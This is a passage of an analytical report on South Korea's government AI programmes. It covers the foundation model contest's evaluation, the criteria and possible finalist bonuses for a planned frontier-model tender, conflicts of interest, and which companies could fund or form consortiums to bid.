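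An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the beginning that elimination would make a company look technically weak. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao declined to try for the vacant place, which suggests that companies take this risk seriously. Their decisions also left the ministry without three well-known applicants.

Keeping the scores secret is a poor remedy, however, because everyone knows who lost. The full scores helped Motif by showing that it had missed third place by 3.2 points and led on benchmarks. They also let outsiders check the arithmetic. Publishing more information would help too. Park Yong-hoo lists nine requests from an anonymous critic, including the spread of the experts' marks, the rules on conflicts of interest and the order in which users saw the models. None of these three can be worked out from the total scores.

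The ministry says the four teams helped to set the second-round criteria and raised no objection after it announced the final plan. This weakens Motif's complaint about the weights, which Motif knew beforehand. But the teams had no say over how the panels would react to their names, and their agreement does not prove that the test is accurate, because each company has an interest in asking for more weight on its own strengths.

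### What the third round will measure

The ministry had not settled the criteria by 3 November, two months into the third round. 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*, reports that the ministry was discussing a user test that would hide the names of the company and the model. An industry source said the talks were moving toward such a test.

Officials doubted that hiding the names would work, since a user might identify a model by asking it questions. The organisers could instead collect the questions in advance and show the panel only the answers. That would hide the names better, but the panel could no longer try a long conversation or a multi-step task, where usability matters most.

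The weights could change too. One of the remaining teams told 서 that the ministry never described 40, 35 and 25 as permanent. Another wanted benchmarks to count for less, because a team can raise even a fairly small model's score by concentrating on particular tests. That is a fair point, but also a convenient one for any team that expects to do badly on benchmarks. On the August index, a lower benchmark weight would have helped LG most and Upstage least.

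Kim Kyung-man, then head of the ministry's AI policy office, said at an event in August that global development had shifted towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second round. The ministry would agree new goals and methods with the three companies, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026). At the same event, Minister Bae questioned whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months.

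Revising the criteria regularly keeps the contest from rewarding outdated skills. But the teams must submit their models by the end of January, and a large model takes months to plan and train. If the ministry decides late that coding or Korean conversation should count for more, the result will depend partly on which team guessed the change correctly. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said the ministry should set specific targets and milestones for usability in advance, so that companies can prepare and accept the result.

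### What the results can predict about a larger project

The contest has probably divided its GPUs among too many teams for its results to be a good guide to work at ten times the scale. If every team used its full allocation, the ministry supplied about 2,500 GPUs in the first round, 3,100 in the second and 3,000 in the third. Each remaining team's share grew mainly because other teams left. Assuming rounds of equal length, about a fifth of the computing time went to teams that the ministry later eliminated, and the two finalists will have had just over half.

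That money was not wasted, because the eliminated teams trained engineers and built data that the contest has released. The early rounds also let Motif show its ability, which the ministry would never have seen if it had backed two companies in 2025. The drawback was that no team could attempt a very large model. At the same efficiency, the frontier project's 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs could do in less than two weeks all the computing available to one team over three rounds.

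The contest provides good evidence that a team can design a model, train it from fresh parameters and deliver it on time. Any bidder without such a record would have to prove this in another way. The results also provide some evidence about efficiency. Motif joined months after the others, had the same number of chips as its rivals in the second round, and produced the best model on the international index.

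The ranking of the three remaining teams is much less useful, because it depends a good deal on the tests used and only 1.6 points separated the teams in August. LG fell from first place in January to third in August, and its total dropped by 21.2 points, 13 of them on the benchmarks. Between the two rounds, the ministry had replaced targets that the teams chose themselves with a harder international index and opened the user test to a wider panel, so the drop does not mean that LG's model had become that much worse.

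The scores also do not cover the skills that matter more on a larger cluster. With 10,000 GPUs, parts fail far more often, and the developer has to resume training quickly without losing days of work. A design that works well on 1,000 chips may become unstable or inefficient in a larger run. A company that has managed public support of 40 billion won per round well may also be less careful with 4.7 trillion.

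The training logs that the ministry's expert reviewers examined in the first round would be a better guide than the total scores. They could show how often a team's training runs failed, how long the team took to recover and how much of the chips' rated speed it achieved. The ministry has not published the logs.

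## How bids for the frontier project would be judged

The ministry had not published criteria for the tender by 6 December, so bidders had only officials' remarks from October and what they could infer from the decision to buy shares.

| Part of the judging | Status on 6 December |
|---|---|
| No automatic place for the contest's finalists | Officials have said so |
| Private money to match the state's | Officials have said so |
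| Financial review by the Korea Development Bank | Officials have said so |
| Use of the contest's results | Officials plan it, but have not said how |
| Bonus or priority for the finalists | Officials are considering it |
| Concrete performance target | Officials are discussing it with experts |
| Foreign investors | Officials had not seriously examined it in October |
| Checks on valuation, management, revenue and security | The purchase of shares implies them |

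The last row is an inference. Officials have not listed such checks, but buying several trillion won of shares without them would be strange.

### The performance target

Because the winner will build the frontier model after the tender, the judges can test only a bidder's existing models and assess whether its plan is likely to reach the target. The state could later write the same target into the investment contract, for example as a condition for the next payment.

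Ryu's October goal, a model close to China's best open ones rather than America's best, is loosely defined. 이 quotes him referring to China's upper-tier open models, while in the transcript by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* he also mentions China's "top" model. In both, Ryu uses the verb 버금가다, which means to rank just below something. A Korean model slightly weaker than China's third-best open model might meet the goal if it refers to the upper tier and clearly miss it if it refers to the top model.

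China's best open models are now close to the leading closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. A three-month gap usually means that the leading models reached the same score three months earlier. He used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index the ministry used in the contest's second round.

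The goal Ryu called realistic is only about three months behind the one he called unrealistic. Reaching it may still cost much less, since Moonshot AI trained an earlier Kimi model with a small fraction of the computing its American rivals used. But Korean developers are still far from it, since even Motif's model scored only 47 on the index in August.

Ryu wants to replace the contest's goal of reaching 95 percent of the leading models' performance. The goal is less exact than it looks, because a percentage of a model's test score isn't the same as a percentage of its ability. If the best model scores 90 on an easy test and a Korean model scores 86, the Korean model reaches 96 percent. On a harder test, the same two models might score 40 and 30, which is 75 percent.

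Naming a Chinese model instead helps only if the target also has a date. Suppose the winner delivers its model on 30 June 2028. If the contract named Kimi K3.1 Pro as it stood in December 2026, the winner would have to match closed models from about September 2026, which would be 22 months old by delivery. If the contract named the best Chinese open model on the delivery date, and the gap was still three months, the winner would have to match closed models from March 2028. An official could describe either target as "China's top open model", but the later one requires about 19 months more progress.

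The test must be defined just as precisely, because Artificial Analysis can change what its index includes and a model often scores higher when given more computing time per answer. Park Seung-hee of Nara Knowledge Information said evaluators should record the model version and surrounding system they tested, so that others can check the result. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an outside global index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the score, because a larger share would direct Korean public money towards doing well on a foreign leaderboard. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, said a sovereign model must also suit Korea's factories, language, culture and security needs.

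All three were commenting on the contest. Their advice matters more for the frontier project if payments depend on meeting the target, because a company that needs a particular score to receive a trillion won will train its model for that score.

The ministry could combine a fixed target with a moving one. The fixed target would be a minimum score on named tests by a set date, which investors could assess before committing money. The moving target would be the gap, in months, between the winner's model and China's best open model on delivery, and the state could pay extra if the gap was small. A winner judged only on the fixed target could meet it with an outdated model. But if the moving target were the only one, the winner's income would depend partly on what Moonshot AI or Alibaba released that spring, and investors would want a lower share price in return for the risk.

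### What a bonus for the finalists could change

The contest's two finalists will have to apply like everyone else, and the case for giving them a bonus weakened within hours of Ryu's October briefing. In 안's transcript, Ryu says the ministry had not decided whether to support the finalists in 2027 as originally planned or in some other way. That night the ministry confirmed the original support, so a bonus in the tender would add to what the contest promised them rather than compensate them for losing it.

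In the Q&A published by 이, Ryu says the ministry was considering an incentive for finalists that joined either the frontier project or the programme to spread AI through industry. Extra help in the industry programme would reward finalists without affecting the tender or disadvantaging anyone who bids for the 4.7 trillion won.

The effect of a bonus depends on how close the bids are. The criteria, weights and scores in this example are invented.

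| Criterion | Maximum | Finalist | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical record and training plan | 40 | 31 | 33 |
| Private money and business plan | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Team | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Management and security | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| Total before any bonus | 100 | 74 | 77 |

With a two-point bonus, the outsider still wins by 77 to 76. A three-point bonus produces a tie, and a four-point bonus wins the finalist the project. If the ministry instead raised the finalist's score by a percentage, 4 percent would leave it just behind, at 76.96, and 5 percent would put it ahead, at 77.7. Giving the finalist priority only in a tie would not change the result.

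A five-point bonus could decide the tender if scores are as close as they were in the contest's second round, when 4.8 points separated first place from last. It would have lifted Motif from last place to first in that round, with 70.8 points against SK Telecom's 70.6.

The ministry might also reward the same achievement twice. It plans to use the contest's results in the selection, so a finalist may earn technical points that no outsider can get. If five of the 40 technical points depended on the contest and the finalists also received a five-point bonus, an outsider would start ten points behind. The ministry could avoid this by letting outsiders submit their models to the same tests as the finalists and giving equal points for equal results.

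Consortiums make the rule harder to write. If any group that included a finalist received the bonus, other companies would try to recruit one, and a finalist could demand a larger share of the company for joining. If only the leading member counted, a group might put a finalist in charge on paper while another company ran the project. If both finalists led rival bids, the bonus would give neither an advantage over the other but would still put all other bidders at a disadvantage.

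Another question is whether a finalist that wins should keep the GPUs it has from the contest. On 6 October, the lawmaker Han Jun-ho called on the government to prevent the two programmes from duplicating GPUs and funding, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. A thousand older chips would add little to the winner's computing power, and another team could make better use of them.

A tie-break seems the most defensible form of priority. It would acknowledge the finalists' work but could not overturn a better bid.

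### What an investor has to check

The state cannot easily recover money it has paid for shares, so the ministry has to find problems before it signs the contract. The Korea Development Bank's review will presumably cover financial problems, but the bank is less able to judge a plan for training a model.

The ministry would check the private money first, because the project needs it to start. A bidder could supply signed commitments that state each investor's amount, payment date and conditions, along with the board decisions approving them. Letters of interest prove very little, as the ministry learned with the National AI Computing Center. Even a signed commitment may be worthless if each investor will pay only after the others have, or if a bidder counts a loan from one consortium member to another as new money. The ministry must also check for side agreements that guarantee an investor's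 return, because these would leave the other shareholders, including the state, with more of the risk.

Audited accounts, independent appraisals and recent share sales would all help the state to value an existing business that a bidder contributes. But the price in a share sale can overstate a company's value if the investor also got the right to be paid before other shareholders when the company is sold or goes bankrupt. If such an investor paid 10 billion won for 1 percent of a startup, the price would imply that the whole company is worth 1 trillion won, but ordinary shares without this right would be worth less than the investor's. The state should therefore see the terms of earlier investments as well as the prices. It should also choose the appraiser itself.

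Judging the training plan requires people who have trained large models. Developers usually train a series of small models first and use the results to predict how a larger one will perform. A bidder could show the predictions it recorded before an earlier run alongside the actual results. Logs of failed runs would be just as useful, but a bidder may leave out the worst ones. Judges could guard against this by choosing a saved point in a past run and watching the team resume training from it. That would show whether the team can reproduce its own work, but not whether its methods will work on 10,000 GPUs.

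To assess a bidder's staff, the ministry needs names rather than a headcount. A bid could include signed statements from the engineers who would lead the work, stating what share of their time they would give it. Otherwise, a consortium could list famous researchers who have only agreed to advise it, or people who also appear in a rival's bid. Some engineers will leave after the selection despite having signed, so the investment contract could let the state delay a payment until the company has replaced them.

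The revenue plan may be the easiest part to inflate, because nobody knows what customers will pay for a model that does not exist yet. Signed purchase contracts are better evidence than forecasts, but they are weaker evidence when the customer is also a shareholder, who may promise to buy to help the bid and later ask for a discount. Judges could ask every bidder to recalculate its plan at half the price, since free Chinese models will push prices down. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, told 김 that the government should judge its AI budget by how many companies grow and how much economic value they create. That is a reasonable measure of public benefit, but a shareholder also needs to know how much of that value would reach the company, which could help thousands of firms and still lose money if it charged very little.

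To show how the company would be managed, a bidder could submit a draft shareholder agreement that specifies who would appoint the chief executive and who would approve contracts with the owners' other businesses. One owner could still control the company, whatever the voting rules, if it supplied the data centre, the engineers and the main customers. Judges can detect some of this dependence by listing everything the company would buy from its owners. They should also ask how long it would take to replace each supplier.

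Security matters more for this model than for most because Ryu has described it as a national security asset. Anyone who copied the trained parameters would have the model without paying to train it. A bidder could submit its rules on who may access the parameters, along with results from outside specialists who had tried to break into its systems. But those results would cover only its existing systems, and the new cluster would have different equipment, more staff and perhaps another operator, so the state would need to repeat the test before the main training run. Foreign investors are a separate concern because they may gain access to technical information even with a small stake.

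If the ministry added up points for all these matters, an excellent technical plan could make up for missing funding. It would be safer to require committed funding and basic security for entry, and to score only the bids that meet both requirements. There is little reason to score valuation, because the state can negotiate a lower share price if a bidder's valuation is too high.

### Judges with ties to the bidders

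The contest's second round gives some idea of the ministry's practice. About 1,400 people applied for the public part of the user panel, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The organisers drew 200 at random, had them sign pledges about their employers and possible conflicts of interest, and checked them one by one. They turned some away over conflicts, others never submitted answers, and 185 took part. The organisers also screened for people who gave one company only the highest or lowest marks.

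These careful checks applied to a panel that controlled 10 of the 100 points. The professional reviewers matter more, and they come from a narrow group. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* reports on a parliamentary audit in which lawmakers examined five years of reviews at the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which organised the contest's reviews. The busiest tenth of the agency's active reviewers, 320 people, had done 4,589 of 12,058 reviews, or 38 percent. One person had done 38 reviews. The agency's head, Park Yun-kyu, promised to re-examine repeated appointments, and the ministry said it would check the overlap in the contest.

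Finding new judges for the frontier tender will be difficult. Few Koreans have worked on a very large training run, and many of them are current or former employees of a likely bidder or do research with one. Foreign experts would have fewer ties, but bidders may not want to show them confidential methods.

Experts with close ties to a bidder should stay out of the whole evaluation, even if that leaves a smaller panel. A common compromise is to let them judge every bid except that company's, but in a tender with a single winner, they can help the company just as much by giving its rivals low marks. The Korea Development Bank may need a similar rule for its own staff, since it lends to many large companies and could be reviewing a bid from one of its borrowers.

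Bidders also need time to object. Motif questioned how the ministry converted benchmark results into points and whether the expert and user reviews were fair, according to 서울신문's *모티프 “성능 지표 1등인데 독파모 탈락”… 평가기준 공개 요청·이의 신청* (2026). By 11 September the ministry had rejected the objection and put off giving detailed reasons, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. A similar delay in the tender could make an objection pointless, because the state might already have bought shares in the winner. The ministry should give its reasons with the result and wait for objections before it signs the contract.

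Ryu said the ministry would ask teams in the contest's third round to sign a statement that they understood the criteria. Bidders for the frontier project could sign a similar statement, which would make it harder for them to complain later about weights they already knew. But signing it wouldn't mean they had accepted a conflict of interest that nobody had told them about.

The most sensitive case is the minister, Bae, who led LG AI Research until he joined the government in mid-2025. His former employer is one of the three teams left in the contest. Korea's law on public officials' conflicts of interest, in force since 2022, covers officials who allocate public funds, including equity investments. They must report in writing and ask to step aside when a decision concerns an organisation they worked for in the two years before taking office. On its face, this would apply to Bae if LG bid,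 but he would file the report with the ministry's own conflict-of-interest officer, who is his subordinate.

Stepping aside when the bids arrive might also be too late, because the ministry will decide on the finalists' bonus and the weight of benchmarks before any company formally applies. Those decisions could favour one bidder as much as the final scoring could. Based on the August results, for example, LG would have gained most from a lower benchmark weight.

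The ministry does not appear to have favoured LG so far. LG's team fell to third place in August, and the ministry's first plan for the frontier work would have suited LG better if it reached the final. Still, losing bidders would have an obvious reason to doubt an LG win if Bae had approved it.

At the October audit, Park Jeong-ha asked about privilege for a particular group, which is a related issue. But neither 서 nor 이 reports that anyone asked about Bae's former employer or that Bae promised to step aside, though the matter may have come up elsewhere. The ministry could address it in the tender notice by naming the official who will approve the criteria and the winner, and stating whether Bae will take part in either decision.

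## The likely bidders and their possible alliances

No company appears to have declared a bid by 6 December, and none has publicly ruled one out. The press mainly discusses LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, because they are the three teams left in the foundation model contest and the ministry may give the contest's finalists an advantage. On 10 September, ZDNet Korea asked in a headline whether the government would put together a new development team, but officials have not named a candidate since.

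The silence probably doesn't mean that companies are uninterested, since they have little reason to announce a bid before the ministry publishes the terms. In a cybersecurity tender in August, the main bidders were still changing partners on the day of the deadline. The known refusals were all for smaller programmes. Naver Cloud, Kakao and NC AI declined to compete for the contest's vacant place in January, and Naver Cloud later stayed out of AI for All, the project to give the public free AI services.

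### The three teams left in the contest

All three teams have trained a large language model from newly initialized parameters. The table gives the models' August scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Motif's eliminated model scored 47. The size of A.X K2 comes from *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026). The last column gives the estimated compute used to train each first-round model, calculated from the companies' published figures with the same rule as for Kimi K2.

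| Team | Newest contest model | Index score | First-round model | Operations to train it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | Solar Open, 102 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2, 688 billion parameters | 35 | A.X K1, 519 billion parameters | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | K-EXAONE, 236 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

A model's size is a poor guide to how much computing it took to train. A.X K1 had five times as many parameters as Solar Open but took only about 40 percent more computing, because both models use a small part of their parameters for each token.

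A 90-day run on the frontier project's 10,000 GPUs would involve 135 to 190 times as many operations as these first-round runs. The teams have received more chips since then, but none of the three has shown it can manage a run that large. As far as is publicly known, no other Korean developer has either.

The two finalists can choose between the frontier project and industrial models. According to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Bae told parliament on 6 October that the contest should spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier model should tackle problems nobody could solve before and respond to cybersecurity threats.

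Lee Seong-yeob, the Korea University specialist who criticised the overlap between the programmes in August, doubts that the programmes will keep separate customers. He told the newspaper that once a frontier model exists, Korean companies and public institutions will probably use it instead of the contest's models. If he is right, a finalist that chooses the industrial track could lose customers to the winner of the tender within a year or two. The risk is smaller with customers who want a cheap model that runs on their own computers, or one trained on data they will not send elsewhere.

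LG AI Research has the least need to lead a frontier bid, because its parent group's appliance, battery and chemical companies can use its models in their factories. The Korea Times reported that the cloud company Elice joined LG's contest team in February to offer K-EXAONE to public agencies and businesses from Elice's modular data centres. LG could pursue this work and still join another company's frontier consortium, unless the ministry makes the finalists choose. Staying out of the frontier project altogether would be risky, because a Korean rival would then have ten times as many GPUs.

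SK Telecom seems the most likely of the three to bid. *네이버·LG vs SKT·업스테이지…보안 특화 AI 경쟁 본격화* (박, 2026), an ETNews report, describes it as trying to sweep the country's main AI projects, since it entered the contest, AI for All and the cybersecurity tender in turn. Its original contest team included the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions, and researchers from Seoul National University and KAIST. Its trials in defence and manufacturing would give it a start on the industrial track, but given its record, it would probably find it hard to pass up the largest project.

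Upstage has the highest index score of the three and the least money. In February it recruited HyperAccel, which designs chips for running language models, and RLWRLD, a robotics startup that would look for profitable uses of robots in hotels, logistics and retail. Those partners suit the industrial track. But larger companies have also sought Upstage as a partner, as KT did in AI for All and SK Telecom did in the cybersecurity tender. It could join a frontier consortium in the same way, designing the model while others supply most of the money.

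### Companies outside the contest

Naver Cloud is probably the strongest outsider. It has its own model, HyperCLOVA X, and already runs GPUs for the state in data centres that it is adapting for Vera Rubin. Its withdrawal from AI for All in August gives some idea of what would persuade it to bid. On 9 August, *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (박, 2026) listed Naver Cloud among the companies recruiting partners for AI for All. According to *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동* (이, 2026), it had dropped out by the deadline nine days later, preferring to concentrate on business and public-sector customers.

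Nam reports more specific concerns about the tight timetable, the need to use other companies' models, and the low return Naver expected on its investment. Another defeat could also have hurt Naver's reputation, after its elimination from the contest in January raised doubts about its AI. Most of these concerns apply to the frontier project, which involves much more money and publicity.

However, Naver Cloud competed for the cybersecurity project and promised to add more GPUs of its own than the state would supply. It seems willing to invest heavily when it leads the work and can sell the result to its existing customers. A frontier tender that offered it only a minority stake and a hosting contract would be less attractive, though the hosting might still earn it steady income at much lower risk.

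KT and Kakao failed to get into the contest in 2025, KT with its Mi:dm models and Kakao with Kanana. They have since won places in AI for All, where Kakao plans to reach users through its messaging app and KT through the Daum portal and partners' apps. Neither has had a model in the contest's published rankings, so each would have to prove its technical ability in the tender or bring in a developer that has already proved its own. Both work with foreign AI suppliers, KT with Microsoft and Kakao with OpenAI, and the ministry might ask how those agreements would affect a national model.

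Motif Technologies built the Korean model with the highest index score but has little capital, the opposite of KT's position. The two already work together in AI for All. NC AI had joined the same consortium by 12 October, when the consortium's 17 members met in Seoul, according to Telecompaper's *KT consortium plans December launch for integrated AI service*. KT could therefore assemble a frontier bid from companies it already knows, with Motif or Upstage in charge of the model.

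Samsung Electronics and SK hynix do not appear as bidders in the main reports on the tender, although the two memory chip makers have by far the most money. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, would be a more natural participant because it already hosts GPUs for the state and leads the consortium for the National AI Computing Center. Hyundai Motor Group is buying GPUs for its own companies, so it would make a better customer or minor investor than a leader. Universities are likely to join as consortium members, as several did in the cybersecurity tender.

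### Who could afford the private match

If the state required private investors to match its funding, a bidder would need about 4.7 trillion won. The next table compares this sum with the operating profits the companies reported for 2025.

| Company | Operating profit in 2025, trillion won | Years of profit needed for a 4.7 trillion won match |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 47.2 | 0.1 |
| Samsung Electronics | 43.6 | 0.1 |
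| LG Electronics | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| KT | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Naver | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| SK Telecom | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Kakao | 0.7 | 6.4 |

These figures are only a rough guide to what each company could spend. Operating profit is calculated before interest and tax, and companies also use it to pay for dividends and new equipment. But they can also use savings, borrow or sell assets. The year was also unusual for both telecoms companies. SK Telecom's profit fell from 1.8 trillion won the year before because of a data breach, while property sales raised KT's.

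LG AI Research is not in the table because it is a laboratory funded by the LG group's companies, which would have to make the investment. Upstage and Motif would depend on investors. If a startup worth 1 trillion won before the investment raised 4.7 trillion won from the state and another 4.7 trillion from private investors, its existing owners would keep 9.6 percent of the company. At a starting value of 3 trillion won, they would keep 24 percent. A startup could still provide the project's technical leadership, but its founders' shares would no longer give them control of the company.

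Only the two chipmakers could easily pay the whole match. Their directors would still have to explain why a memory company should own half of an AI developer, and neither company needs a stake in a Korean developer to sell memory for Nvidia's processors. If five companies split the match equally, each would pay 940 billion won, which is 38 percent of KT's 2025 profit and 88 percent of SK Telecom's.

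SK Telecom plans to spread the cost of its AI data centres by moving them and its undersea cables into a new company, SK Horizon (박, 2026, *막대한 AI 인프라 투자 규모…GSMA가 SKT 주목한 이유*). SK Telecom will keep 51 percent, while the American investment firm KKR and a group of two Korean investment firms will take the other 49 percent. A ZDNet Korea headline in August put the outside investment at more than 3 trillion won.

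The same split would make the matching investment in the frontier project more affordable for SK Telecom, which would put in about 2.4 trillion won while financial investors put in 2.3 trillion. But because the state would hold half of the company, SK Telecom would own only 25.5 percent, rather than the majority it keeps in SK Horizon. A model with no customers yet would also be harder to sell to investment firms than data centres, which earn rent. If KKR wanted to take part, SK Telecom would first need to know whether the ministry will allow foreign investors.

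SK Telecom has other possible sources of money. It invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, and if it still has the shares, it could sell some. It could also ask SK hynix, another SK group company, to invest. SK hynix's shareholders might object, and Korean competition law forbids group companies from supporting one another on unfairly generous terms. Still, SK is the only group in the table with both a team left in the contest and a company that could pay the match from a small part of one year's profit.

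No single company has both a leading Korean model and easy access to 4.7 trillion won. LG could perhaps lead a bid backed by several of its own companies, and Naver could lead one with one or two large investors. KT would need a model developer as well as money. Kakao, Upstage and Motif could supply customers or technology, but they would need much richer partners.

### How the cybersecurity bidders paired off

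The cybersecurity tender is the best recent evidence of which companies would work together, because the state chose a single consortium and the bidders included all three remaining contest teams. The state offered the winner 256 B200 GPUs for ten months to build a model that specialises in defending computer systems.

Observers had expected separate bids from Naver Cloud, LG CNS and SK Telecom. LG CNS had planned to build on EXAONE with other LG companies. Applications closed at 2 p.m. on 26 August, and that day Naver Cloud and LG CNS submitted a joint bid with LG AI Research and LG Uplus. SK Telecom brought in Upstage at the last moment. *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (최, 2026) lists the specialists on each side, including the security company Theori with Naver and LG, and AhnLab with SK Telecom. Each consortium had two developers with their own foundation models.

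박 suggests that SK Telecom's recruitment of Upstage helped push Naver and LG together. That is plausible, since a side with one model would look weaker than a rival with two. If so, an alliance between two strong companies in the frontier tender could soon prompt others to form their own.

The Naver consortium won on 3 September, eight days after the deadline. It had 32 members, and the ministry praised its technology, its development strategy and its broad partnership between industry, universities and research institutes, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Both of the losing side's contest models had scored higher than K-EXAONE 2.0 on the general index that month, so benchmark scores did not decide the result. However, a security project reasonably rewards security data and expertise that a general index does not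 measure.

The tender also shows that contest rivals will cooperate when the terms suit them. SK Telecom and Upstage worked together on the bid while competing to survive the contest. But the partners were dividing up work and GPU time, not buying shares in a new company. Two groups can merge their applications on the last day if they only have to agree on tasks. Merging would be much harder if each partner needed its board's approval to spend a trillion won, so the serious frontier alliances will probably have to form well before the deadline.

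The frontier project would also have about 150 times the computing power of the cybersecurity project. Partners that tolerate an awkward division of work for ten months may demand much more control over a project that large.

If the August pairings returned, with Naver and LG AI Research bidding against SK Telecom and Upstage, a bonus for the contest's finalists could favor one side. If LG dropped out in February, both finalists would be on the SK Telecom and Upstage side, and only that side would benefit. If SK Telecom or Upstage dropped out instead, each side would have one finalist, and equal bonuses would cancel out. Naver and LG therefore have a reason to oppose a large bonus before the result is known, while SK Telecom and Upstage have a reason to want one.

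### Three winners in AI for All

Companies formed different alliances for AI for All. Six applicants entered by the 18 August deadline, and ten days later the ministry chose the consortiums led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. These three share 512 B200 GPUs this year and will receive help with their running costs from 2027. The unsuccessful applicants were a consortium led by the software company ESTsoft and two smaller AI companies, Genon and MKD, which each applied alone.

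The rules required companies to cooperate. According to *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)* (서, 2026), at least half of the models in each service had to be Korean models that met the contest's independence standard. At least 30 percent had to be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20 percent could be foreign.

SK Telecom's service will therefore use models from Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research, but Nam lists none of them as members of its consortium. Upstage and Motif joined KT's consortium, and LG AI Research joined Kakao's, along with LG Uplus, LG CNS and LG Electronics. Late that afternoon, *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026) still reported that LG Uplus was forming its own consortium around LG AI Research, so either LG changed its plans very late or the report was wrong.

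| Company | Foundation model contest | AI for All | Cybersecurity tender |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Leads a remaining team | With Kakao | With Naver Cloud, won |
| SK Telecom | Leads a remaining team | Leads a winning consortium | Led the losing bid |
| Upstage | Leads a remaining team | With KT | With SK Telecom, lost |
| Naver Cloud | Left in January | Did not apply | Led the winning bid |
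| Motif Technologies | Left in August | With KT | No reported role |
| NC AI | Left in January | With KT by October | No reported role |
| KT | Failed to enter in 2025 | Leads a winning consortium | No reported role |
| Kakao | Failed to enter in 2025 | Leads a winning consortium | No reported role |

Upstage and LG AI Research each had different partners in each programme, so these alliances do not look permanent. Companies seem to choose partners for each project based on its rules and what they lack.

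Sharing models in a public service is much easier than building one together. A chatbot operator can send one question to Solar and another to EXAONE, and pay each developer for its model's use. Partners building a frontier model must choose one design and one main training plan, so they have to agree on whose methods to use. AI for All is therefore good evidence that these companies can license models to one another, but weak evidence that their engineers could develop one together.

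### One national consortium or rival bids

The idea of a single national effort predates the tender. In early July, Kim and Han (2026) reported in *Government* that the ministry saw mobilising the nation's resources as the key to developing a Mythos-level AI model. When the ministry presented its budget in September, 서 noted criticism that the contest had spread GPUs across too many companies early on and taken too long to choose a winner. Lee Seong-yeob, who wanted one continuous scheme, also told Lee that concentrating on frontier AI could be more effective.

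The strongest argument for this view is financial. So few companies can provide the matching funds that several rival consortiums might each fall short. One national group could combine the telecoms companies' capital and LG's factories with Naver's data centres and the startups' engineers. It would also avoid having the winner build the model while many of the country's best engineers work for the losing bidders.

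But engineers could not simply merge the three teams' models into a better one, because A.X, Solar and EXAONE have different designs. A national consortium would have to choose one design or start again, and the developers whose methods it rejected would have less reason to send their best people. Having too many owners could also slow decisions. When a training run goes wrong, someone has to decide within hours whether to stop it, and a committee of five competing companies would be badly suited to doing that.

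Motif's late success in the contest is another reason to keep some competition, because a national team built around the first-round leaders would probably have left Motif out.

If the ministry chooses one winner, the consortiums will compete on paper for a few weeks and all 10,000 GPUs will then go to one of them. Supporters of concentration sometimes overlook this and treat rival bids as if they meant dividing the chips again. The losers spend time and legal fees on their bids, but competition gives the ministry two plans, two budgets and two share prices to compare. A single national consortium would leave the ministry with one take-it-or-leave-it offer, much as the computing centre did.

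Two strong bids, each with one main developer and several investors, would probably serve the ministry best. Judging by the cybersecurity tender, the companies might form such groups without being told to. After the selection, the winner could take on the losing side's engineers and investors, on terms the ministry had published in the tender notice. If those terms were not public from the start, a company might deliberately make a weak bid, expecting to join the winner cheaply later.

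However, if two bids each need an equal match, investors must promise 9.4 trillion won in total, even though only half of it will be spent. Banks and investment firms could support both bids on condition that they pay only the winner, but operating companies would usually have to choose one. If it became clear in January that private money could support only one credible bid, the case for a single consortium would be much stronger.

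Either choice depends on the project's goal. Lee quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, as saying that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and that the government has to define what it wants to achieve. Choi also recommends that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same datasets. If the goal is to improve an existing Korean model, its developer should clearly lead, and a grand alliance would add little. A new design would leave more room for a joint team.

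### What start-ups could gain or lose

Most startups would take part as suppliers or junior partners. Data companies perhaps have the most to gain, because the project's budget includes 800 billion won for training data. Selectstar has worked with SK Telecom, and Crowdworks was on Motif's contest team and later joined Kakao's AI for All consortium. If Crowdworks supplied 2 percent of the data by value, it would receive 16 billion won. But a consortium might ask a data company to work for it exclusively, and the company would then get none of this work if a rival won.

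Korean chip designers could benefit once the model is trained. The winner will train it on Nvidia's GPUs but could run it for customers on chips from Rebellions, FuriosaAI or HyperAccel. These chip designers would need early access to the model's design to make their chips work well with it, and a place in the consortium might give them that access.

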